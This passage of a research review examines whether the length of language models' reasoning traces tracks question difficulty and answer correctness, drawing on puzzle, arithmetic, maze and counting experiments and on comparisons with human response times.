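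Althoubi's comparison is a limited test of what Devic and colleagues claimed, for two reasons. First, switching off Qwen3's trace does not undo its training to reason, because both modes use the same weights. Only the Gemma 3 models provide evidence about the effect of training, and they differ from the others in many ways. Second, Qwen3 still worked through problems with its reasoning off. Its typical response was 1,200 tokens, long enough for a full written solution.

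### How answer format could reconcile the two studies

Althoubi proposes that answer format explains the disagreement, and does not dispute the earlier measurements. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics sets, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Devic and colleagues had used mostly multiple-choice questions, and Althoubi argues that response length hardly varies on these. A competition problem may need a few lines or several pages, so length can increase with difficulty even in a model without reasoning training.

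The multiple-choice range contains all of the earlier study's averages but not all of its results on individual sets, although Althoubi says it contains every result. Length reached 0.829 for iw-SFT on MMLU and 0.823 for Skywork-OR1 on MedQA, both multiple-choice sets.

Guessing gives one reason to expect weaker signals on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then A = K + (1 − K)c. A perfect signal could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives the highest possible AUROC as

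ceiling = [K + ½(1 − K)c] / A

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B was right on 63% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond. Under this assumption, it knew roughly 51% of the answers and guessed another 12% correctly, which puts the ceiling at 0.90. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ceiling was 0.99. Guessing lowers the ceiling somewhat on GPQA-Diamond but can't explain why length never scored above 0.80 on MMLU-Pro.

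The effect of question format is also hard to separate from that of subject. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions are mathematical, while the multiple-choice sets cover many subjects. Devic and colleagues' two short-answer sets help separate the two because their questions are open-ended but not mathematical. On NonambigQA, the AUROC of length in Qwen2.5-32B was 0.51, 0.53 and 0.67 under the three prompts, while in OpenThinker2 it was 0.73 or higher under all three. Open-ended questions alone therefore did not make length a good signal in a model without reasoning training.

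How well response length indicates confidence seems to depend on whether it can vary with the difficulty of the question. Recalling a fact takes little text, and on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5's responses were nearly the same length whether it was right (about 750 characters on average) or wrong (890). Reasoning training gave Skywork-OR1 a way to write more when it could not readily recall a fact, and it averaged about 2,700 characters for right answers and 4,600 for wrong ones. On a competition problem, a model has to write out the steps in any case, so a harder problem can lengthen the response without special training.

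Both studies can then be right about their own questions. Reasoning training makes length informative on questions that a model would otherwise answer in a fixed amount of text, and it adds little where solutions already vary in length. Similarly, in accumulator models, decision time is informative about difficulty only when the person can choose when to stop. If a person has to answer exactly two seconds after seeing each question, decision time is the same for easy and hard questions.

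This account comes from comparing two experiments with different models and questions, and neither tested it directly. A direct test would give the same models the same mathematics problems with and without answer options, before and after reasoning training.

### Moving a length threshold to another benchmark

Althoubi also compared the AUROC of length on MATH-500 with its AUROC on the other four benchmarks pooled. It was lower on the pooled set for all eight configurations, by 0.079 to 0.220. In six of the eight, the AUROC of length fell more than that of any other signal Althoubi compared this way. The AUROC of agreement, which measures how often a model's eight attempts give the same answer, fell by at most 0.167 and rose slightly in one model.

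Length was still useful despite the loss, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.78 on the pooled set. Overfitting cannot explain the loss, because counting tokens involves no parameters to fit. Two other causes are likely. Length was a weaker signal on the multiple-choice benchmarks, which supplied two of the four sets. Pooling also ranks answers from different benchmarks against one another, even though a length that is typical on one may be unusual on another. The figures for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on show this second problem.

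| Benchmark | Average output in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4,896 | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9,458 | 63% |
| AMC | 10,376 | 90% |
| AIME | 16,058 | 72% |

A rule that flagged every response over 8,000 tokens would flag the average AMC response and pass the average MMLU-Pro response, although errors are more common on MMLU-Pro. Responses on GPQA-Diamond and AMC are about equally long, yet the model gets 37% of GPQA-Diamond questions wrong and only 10% of AMC questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the same rule would pass the average Qwen3-32B response, at about 7,200 tokens, and flag the average response from the smaller Olmo 3 model, at about 15,100. Their accuracies were 69% and 55%, respectively.

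In the accumulator models, response time depends on the boundary and the non-decision time as well as the drift rate. Similarly, a competition problem may need more written steps than a science question even when both are easy for the model, and one model may check its work more than another. Ranking responses only against others from the same model and benchmark would remove these differences in typical length, but length would still be a stronger confidence signal for some models and benchmarks than for others.

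Pandey and colleagues' results show this without pooling and with only multiple-choice questions. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC of length was 0.736 on GPQA-Diamond, 0.631 on MMLU-Pro and 0.524 on BBH. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.772, 0.793 and 0.611. Each run covered at most 300 questions, so small differences mean little, but the two models differ by 0.16 on MMLU-Pro. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, which may be why length does worse there. If one kind of task takes many steps and another takes few, length will partly reflect which task the model was doing.

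The highest AUROC for length in that experiment, 0.827 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on BBH, is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with another result from the same run. Pandey and colleagues also calculated the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least trusted ones are progressively removed. Length scored only 0.371 on this measure, while other signals scored 0.90 or more on the same answers.

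GPQA-Diamond also complicates the finding that length works better where accuracy is higher. Averaged over the seven models, the AUROC of length was 0.75 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro, although all eight of Althoubi's configurations were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy alone therefore does not identify the difficulty band. The band and any threshold within it depend on the combination of model and task, so a user would need graded answers from the same model on the same kind of question to set a threshold.

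## Puzzles, mazes and sums whose difficulty is known

Researchers usually infer how hard a benchmark question is from how often models get it wrong. With some tasks they can set the difficulty directly, for instance by adding a disk to a puzzle or a digit to a multiplication, and measure how accuracy and trace length change. Accuracy usually falls steeply at some level of difficulty. Beyond that level, trace length falls on some tasks and rises to the token limit on others.

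### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers analysed 25 responses per model at each size. A simulator checked every move, so one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

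As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined gradually and then dropped to almost zero. Token use rose at first but began to fall near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly far below their token limits. Token use fell most in OpenAI's o3-mini and least in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both versions failed on large ones.

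The rise in tokens fits the prediction that wrong answers have longer traces in a set of mixed difficulty, because larger puzzles produced both longer traces and more errors. The later fall does not fit, because in a test with puzzles of every size, those the model had no chance of solving would have shorter traces than some it could solve. A warning based on long traces would miss many of these unsolvable puzzles.

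### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, argued that the models had not failed to reason and that some of the answers were too long to write out. One model had stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, writing that it wanted "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens.

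The table applies that estimate to puzzles of different sizes. Its last column assumes that DeepSeek-R1 has the same chance of getting each move right, whatever the puzzle's size. The model solved 18.2% of puzzles with 8 disks, which would imply that it got 99.3% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
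| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |

A limit of 64,000 tokens cannot explain failures at 8 disks, and Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move in an 8-disk solution typically came around move 40 or 50. The limit could matter at 12 disks, where writing the list of moves in both the trace and the answer would take about 82,000 tokens. In another Tower of Hanoi test, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a limit of only 30,000 tokens, and no response reached it.

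The last column shows that accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model's error rate per move stays constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 did collapse at 9 disks, as the column implies. But a constant error rate cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not make the first error come earlier in a longer puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

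The models seem to have known the method but failed to carry it out. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The number of disks is therefore a poor match for drift. Adding a disk adds more easy steps but does little to make any one step harder to decide, much like adding letters in the counting task of Xue and colleagues.

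Long answers don't seem to be the only reason for the fall in tokens, since it also occurs when each request asks for the same small number of moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used this design with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size from 3 to 10 disks. Success still dropped at around 8 disks, and the tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then fell once the puzzle was beyond the model. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and began to struggle at 4 disks. Their token use stayed high, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth without making progress. Failures on the same puzzle can therefore be short or long, depending on how the model has to work on it.

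Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. They removed those puzzles, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

On solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved puzzles with three pairs, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. Token use therefore rose with the difficulty of finding a solution rather than with the number of pairs. The accumulator models predict this pattern of slow errors for a set of mixed difficulty.

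Newer systems can solve much larger puzzles if they divide the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, which split the Tower of Hanoi across many model calls and completed more than a million moves, enough to solve 20 disks, without a mistake. Single models still reach a limit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the difficulty of problems such as the Tower of Hanoi and Rubik's Cube, and again found sharp drops from high accuracy to near-random or invalid answers.

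### Multiplication by DeepSeek-R1

The clearest evidence for a difficulty band comes from multiplication. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply pairs of numbers with the same number of digits. They ran the model six times on each of 40 pairs per digit count, then sorted the traces for each digit count into five groups by length.

The model was always right with numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always wrong with more than 12, regardless of trace length. With 7 to 11 digits, accuracy rose with trace length, peaked, and then fell considerably in the longest traces.

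Trace length was therefore informative only at medium difficulty, as predicted. This is a cleaner test than comparing Omni-MATH with Humanity's Last Exam because only the number of digits changed. Part of the result is unavoidable, since length cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when all are right or all are wrong.

The rise in accuracy before the peak doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which varying drift makes the shortest traces the most accurate. Multiplying two 9-digit numbers by the school method takes 81 single-digit products plus the additions, so a model that writes a very short trace has to skip steps. In accumulator terms, the boundary may differ between attempts. Attempts with a low boundary would then be short and error-prone, while the longest traces would come from attempts that had gone badly.

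Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a long attempt can go wrong in two ways. The model may follow a mistaken approach until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and settle on another.

An AUROC can miss a pattern like this altogether. Suppose that short, medium and long traces are equally common and are right 50%, 90% and 50% of the time. The AUROC of length is then exactly 0.5, although accuracy varies considerably with length. A reviewer who checked only the long traces would find fewer than half of the errors. Plotting accuracy against length would reveal the pattern.

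The band has probably moved to larger numbers in some newer models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports multiplication scores of 97.8% for GPT-5, 63.6% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 42.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with as much reasoning as possible. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 14.2%. An answer counted as right if its first 15 significant digits matched, so these scores are not directly comparable with the DeepSeek-R1 results.

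*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Mistakes in carrying or aligning digits accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude's. Like the Tower of Hanoi results, these errors suggest that models slip while following a known procedure.

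### Maze models and familiar problems

When a known algorithm can solve a puzzle, researchers can compare trace length with the number of operations the algorithm takes. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Performative Thinking?*, using a small language model they trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path and a record of how the search algorithm A* found that path. A* explores the cells that seem to lie on the shortest route, and the researchers measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* took to solve it. The trained model wrote its own search record before giving a path.

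All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces corridors without loops. The model was right on 80% of new mazes of this kind. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between the lengths of the model's traces and those of the A* records. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, probably because a few traces were far too long. On mazes with scattered walls and possible loops, generated in the style of the earlier Searchformer project, both correlations were 0.02.

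Even on grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100, and on some of the easiest its trace ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and that its apparent link with difficulty comes from approximate recall.

These results contradict the assumption that problems requiring more work produce longer traces. But they do not fully separate the effect of unfamiliar mazes from the effect of failing to solve them, because the model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes. There is little reason to expect a trace that goes wrong from the start to match the length of a correct search. The 0.98 also reflects successful imitation, since the researchers had trained the model to copy A* records. That training did not reward it for deciding when more search was worthwhile.

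Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model only on mazes whose A* records had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range and 73% of easier mazes with shorter records. Accuracy fell to 35% for records of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16% for 4,000 to 4,500. The shorter records were outside the training range too, so unfamiliar length alone did not cause the failures. The amount of work also seems to matter.

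A further experiment shows that a model's trace can be only loosely related to the problem it is solving. The researchers trained a model on the same Wilson mazes and correct paths, but gave each maze the search record of a different one. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 80% for the normally trained model and 10% for one trained without search records. Its traces described the wrong search, so their length could hardly measure its progress on the maze it was given. Valmeekam and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model.

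### Counting past the limit

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas. They set difficulty by the length of the row. A model's counting capacity is the longest row it counts exactly more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

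Accuracy stayed near 100% up to this capacity and then collapsed, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as long as the capacity. Within capacity, token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of items, at 9 to 230 tokens per item in six reasoning models. Token use jumped just past capacity. In one model, the median over ten successive rows rose from 1,400 tokens just below capacity to 21,000 just above it. In another, it rose from 16,000 to the maximum of 32,768.

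For such models, long traces are a strong sign of error across rows of different lengths, as predicted for a mixed set. Shojaee and colleagues found that token use fell on hopeless problems, but it did not fall here.

The signal is much weaker among rows above capacity. The median trace in these rows had about 2,100 tokens when the answer was right, 2,700 when it was a wrong number and 6,400 when the model gave no number. Nearly all traces in the last group had reached the token limit, so only the gap between 2,100 and 2,700 matters for a warning about wrong answers. The weaker signal fits the prediction that restricting the range of difficulty weakens the link between length and error. But this is not a clean test, because the figures pool many models with different typical lengths and include only 80 right answers above capacity.

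Many of the extra tokens added no useful evidence. In 434 of 697 wrong responses, the number given did not follow from the visible reasoning. In some traces, a number appeared before any counting, and every later check matched it. Others repeated nearly the same count until the tokens ran out. Noise in an accumulator model tends to cancel as evidence builds up, but repeated checks do not remove a mistake they all share.

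These limits apply to recent models too. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, Grok 4.6 had 226, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 with reasoning on. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on left the median capacity unchanged, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens. On a different task, tracking objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised capacity by a median factor of 4.6 in 13 models. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what a model can usefully write down. It can record where each object is after every swap, but writing down a running count does not show which of many identical items the count had reached.

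### Giving up or running out of familiar patterns

The fall in tokens on large puzzles resembles the inverted U of optimal stopping, in which people spend little time on problems they know to be nearly hopeless. That theory also suggests why counting gives a different result. A Tower of Hanoi prompt includes the number of disks, so the model has the puzzle's size from the start, whereas in the counting task it has to work out the number of items. Gonçalves's theory predicts longer times on harder problems when people cannot adjust to the difficulty in advance.

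Stopping early on the largest puzzles may also have made little difference to accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues describe the fall in token use as a fundamental limitation of reasoning models, but they found that extra attempts did not help at those sizes. If longer traces wouldn't have helped either, using fewer tokens was reasonable. Their analysis of the traces is weaker support for this view, because on puzzles it failed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often fixed on a wrong solution early and continued without recovering. That is a poor use of tokens under any stopping rule.

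Newer models show a similar fall on hard mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into levels from 0, where models sometimes succeed, to 3. From level 0 to level 3, the average length of failed attempts fell from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens, which suggests they abandoned each approach sooner.

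Counting only failed attempts exaggerates the fall in length, because failed attempts at level 0 were longer than successful ones. Across all attempts, DeepSeek's average length fell by 13% instead of 31%, and Kimi K2.6's rose from 59,200 to 64,100.

The rival explanation is that models write at length when a problem resembles their training data and lose the pattern when it does not. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing because the latter may be rarer on the web. Lawsen's alternative is that each Tower of Hanoi move follows a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs is also evidence against a simple version of the familiarity account, since worked examples of that size must be very rare. A model could still have learned a short routine from small examples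 and repeated it.

Familiarity can explain why trace length stops tracking difficulty, but it does not by itself predict whether traces become shorter or longer. The maze model often wrote far too much on unfamiliar grids. Explaining why traces get shorter on large puzzles requires a further assumption, for example that most responses to very large-looking problems in the model's training were short.

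To separate the explanations, a researcher could disguise the Tower of Hanoi by keeping its rules but replacing the disks and pegs with unfamiliar objects. The disguise might also make the puzzle harder, so the comparison should use familiar and disguised puzzles with the same success rate and the same gain from a larger token budget. Optimal stopping predicts traces of similar length for the two, while the familiarity account predicts different lengths.

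Changing the cost of tokens would test the stopping account more directly. In Gonçalves's formula, average time peaks at a drift proportional to the square root of the cost of time. Cutting the cost to a quarter should therefore move the peak to problems with half the drift and make the average time at the peak four times as long. If familiarity alone determines reasoning length, the peak should stay at the same puzzle size. The test works only if the model responds to the cost, which a researcher could check on easier puzzles.

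Small models trained from scratch allow another test, because the researcher controls all their training data. The researcher could train a model on easy and hard mazes but none of medium difficulty. If its accuracy on new mazes changed smoothly from easy through medium to hard, but its trace lengths became erratic on the medium ones, the cause would be the model's unfamiliarity with medium mazes.

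## Human response times and model token counts on the same problems

Researchers can directly set the difficulty of a maze or a multiplication problem, but not of most questions. Human response times offer another measure of difficulty that does not depend on a model's errors. If sequential sampling describes both people and language models, the problems that slow people down should also lengthen a model's reasoning traces. In several experiments they did, though researchers disagree about what this match means.

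### Seven kinds of reasoning problem

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek-R1, the same seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (such as working out who is tallest from a chain of comparisons), intuitive judgments about causes, and the coloured-grid puzzles known as ARC. The researchers timed people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted reasoning tokens because, according to MIT News, processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

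*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between people's average time and the model's token count within a single kind of problem. Hu and Wang give the average as 0.57, so token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in human times. Across the seven kinds of problem, average times and average token counts correlated at 0.97.

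The 0.97 correlation is less informative than it looks, because it is based on only seven points and the kinds of problem differ in much more than how hard they are to decide. Almost any measure of work would rank a short sum below a grid puzzle. When Hu and Wang left out the grid puzzles and used two other models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation across the remaining six tasks was about 0.89. The correlations within a task are a better test because they compare problems with the same format.

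### Reading time and noisy traces

Questions vary in length even within a task. People take longer to read the longer ones, and a model may write more because it restates the question. In a sequential sampling model, reading is part of non-decision time, so a match between response times and token counts that is due to question length would not be evidence about decisions.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured how closely human response times and model token counts match apart from the effect of item length. The items were 160 very short stories, each with a beginning, an ending and two possible explanations of what happened in between. About 30 people chose the better explanation for each story. Item length correlated with their response times at 0.67, so reading affected the times a great deal. After Arthur removed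 the effect of length, the token counts of seven reasoning models still correlated with human times at between 0.23 and 0.55.

DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training that Arthur told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model its developers built from V3, had a correlation of 0.33, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reasoning training produces the match between token counts and human response times.

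These correlations probably understate how closely the models' typical token counts follow human response times, because each token count came from a single trace, while each human time was averaged over many people. When Arthur averaged 25 traces per story, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. Sequential sampling models predict this increase, because single decision times vary widely even at a fixed drift rate. Arthur also made the models' word choice more random for these runs, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

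The match does not extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared human response times and token counts on 50 items built from pseudowords, which are invented words that look as if they could be real. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but the results as a whole did not support a general match. With 50 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a match as weak as some of Arthur's.

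### The exchange in PNAS

The journal PNAS, which published the study by de Varda and colleagues, printed three critical letters in 2026 and a reply to each.

Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike but use different mechanisms, as Hu and Wang recount. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing how effort varies with the problem, and that this similarity needs explaining whether or not the mechanisms are the same. Effort could vary similarly in people and models because both have adapted to the same problems. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a model gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary.

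In the second letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of the seven tasks, including a condition with no reasoning trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They also compared 12 sums with one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model used about as many tokens on both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write more on hard-looking problems because their training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions.

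De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length follows the main sources of difficulty in arithmetic. Hu and Wang later applied the same kind of analysis to 168 arithmetic problems. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, problems with two and three numbers, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. The harder version had the longer average trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was a comparison of one-digit with two-digit numbers, which Vankov and colleagues had also compared.

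The count of 48 overstates the evidence. It is closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times, because each was made at three effort settings that hardly changed the models' arithmetic traces. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same difference. This finer match is harder to explain as a habit of writing more on anything that looks difficult.

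Some evidence also suggests that imitation is not the full explanation. Hu and Wang cite an experiment on distillation, in which student models learn to imitate stronger models' traces. The original models' token counts had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for the students' token counts. If the match came from copying long solutions to hard problems, the students should have kept more of it. But 0.34 is well above zero, so imitation could account for part of the match.

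The accuracy finding is a more serious problem for comparing token counts with decision time. If a model answers equally well without a trace, it may have been able to settle on the answer before writing anything. Most of the tokens would then resemble non-decision time, even if their number still rose with difficulty. This objection applies only where the trace makes no difference to accuracy, which is most likely on problems that are easy for the model.

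The third letter came from Yueqing Hu, one of the two researchers behind the later effort experiment. Hu argued that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can reflect how much thinking a problem takes even if the trace is not an accurate record. People's spoken accounts of their reasoning are not fully accurate either, but their response times are still informative.

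The reply answers the part of the objection about whether the reasoning is an accurate record, because a sequential sampling model uses how long a decision takes and ignores what the person says about it. But length can also be unrelated to the problem, as when the maze model solved new mazes while writing out searches that belonged to different ones. Experiments need to test whether length reflects how much work a problem takes for each kind of task, and the human data support a link on most of the tasks so far.

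### Effort settings as a candidate boundary

Hu and Wang found that changing a model's reasoning effort setting, which seems comparable to adjusting the boundary in a sequential sampling model, barely changed how well token counts matched human response times. For each of six tasks and each effort level, they correlated the logarithms of token count and human time. On a scale that makes correlations easier to average, the mean was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Statistical tests slightly favoured no difference, by a factor of about 2.4, which Hu and Wang treat as inconclusive. The comparison included only 12 combinations of model and task.

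Changing the boundary should leave the match between human response times and model token counts unchanged. The table shows the effect of doubling the boundary from 1 to 2 in the drift-diffusion model, with the noise set to 1.

| Drift rate | Mean time, boundary 1 | Mean time, boundary 2 | Increase | Accuracy, boundary 1 | Accuracy, boundary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 times | 50% | 50% |
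| 0.5 | 0.92 | 3.05 | 3.3 times | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.93 | 2.5 times | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.1 times | 98% | almost 100% |

The times change a great deal, but the logarithms of the two columns have a correlation of 0.99, so any set of human times would match both columns about equally well. A setting with no effect would also leave the match unchanged, so the correlation with human times cannot distinguish a boundary from a setting that does nothing.

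Token counts and accuracy are more useful. A wider boundary should lengthen traces on every problem, and by a larger factor on harder ones. It should raise accuracy most where the evidence is fairly weak, and hardly at all where the model is already nearly perfect or has no evidence. On arithmetic, the GPT-OSS models used almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort. Doubling the boundary would at least double the decision time even on the easiest problem, so the effort setting did not work as a boundary there. The effect could still be too small to notice if most of an arithmetic trace is routine writing. If nine tenths of the tokens were routine, doubling the rest would lengthen the trace by only a tenth.

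Hu and Wang conclude that the setting is a ceiling on how much the model may write, and that training determines how the model divides its effort among problems. A ceiling would have little effect on short arithmetic traces and more on long ones, which fits their finding of larger changes on the logic and relational tasks. A ceiling fits other models less well. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini used about twice as many tokens at high effort as at medium on both easy and hard Omni-MATH problems. A ceiling should mainly affect the longest traces, and a boundary should lengthen traces more on hard problems than on easy ones, so doubling on both looks more like a general change in how much the model writes.

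The best evidence for a boundary comes from accuracy on the story task. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B on all 160 stories at low and high effort. On the 52 stories that people found hardest, the model got 28 right at low effort and 36 at high effort. On the other 108, it got 104 right at low effort and 102 at high. Extra effort helped only where there was room for improvement, as a wider boundary would. The correlation with human times was 0.34 at low effort and 0.30 at high, a difference well within chance. But checking more alternatives could also improve accuracy on hard problems without changing how much evidence the model needs before it answers.

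The setting might instead work like the penalty on time in Gonçalves's theory, where people abandon hopeless problems early. In the earlier example with three problems, the hardest and the easiest both took about 0.03 on average. If the penalty were a quarter as large, the hardest would take 0.41, the middle one 0.32 and the easiest 0.04. The hardest problem would go from one of the quickest to the slowest, so the match with human times could change considerably. Hu and Wang's results show no sign of this, but their tasks may not have included problems that the models would abandon at low effort.

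Anyone using effort settings to study the boundary should therefore first check that the setting changes token counts on the task, because an unchanged match between token counts and human response times is informative only if it does. For a warning based on reasoning length, a threshold set at one effort level may not work at another, even if both levels rank the problems in the same order.

### Choices without a right answer

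Most of these problems have a correct answer, but Davidson tested whether the match also holds for judgments that have none. In the experiment, 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs, about 27,800 in all. The posts varied in the slur they contained, if any, and in details such as the topic, the author's race and gender, and the number of likes.

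Davidson set the difficulty of each pair of posts in advance by choosing the slurs. The decision should be harder when both posts contained the same term than when one contained a far more offensive term than the other. People took 31% longer on pairs with the same term than on other pairs, and the models used between 51% and 306% more tokens.

Comparing the offensiveness of two posts is closer to the usual sequential sampling experiments than arithmetic is, because there are two options and the difficulty comes from how similar they are. The difference in offensiveness naturally corresponds to the drift rate. Posts in every pair had the same format, so longer questions are unlikely to explain the longer traces.

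The strength of the match depended on how much averaging Davidson did.

| Comparison | Correlation, range over six models | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 0.15 to 0.19 | not estimated |
| 4,284 groups with the same slurs, topics and authors | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 420 groups with the same slurs and topics | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 28 groups with the same slurs | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

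The last column estimates the highest correlation any measure could reach, given the noise in the human averages. Grouping pairs at random left the correlations at about the level for single decisions, so averaging alone did not create the match. The match also did not depend on pairs with identical slurs, since the correlations across the other 21 combinations were still between 0.72 and 0.88. Token counts therefore very closely track how long people take on average for each kind of decision, but they predict the time of a single decision poorly. Human times on single decisions vary so much that even a measure based on the main effects of all the features Davidson varied would correlate with them at only about 0.26.

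People and at least one model also differed in these results. People were slowest when neither post contained an offensive term or when both terms were mild. They took 69% longer on pairs with no slurs than on the most lopsided pairs, but only 26% longer when one post had a homophobic slur and the other a racist one. A race model predicts a pattern like this, but the drift-diffusion model does not. However, the two slurs were not equally offensive, which may have made that decision easier.

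Grok 4, by contrast, used almost 12 times as many tokens on the homophobic and racist pairs as on the most lopsided ones, a larger increase than any of the six models showed on pairs with no slurs. So even when averages match closely, responses to particular kinds of question can be opposite.

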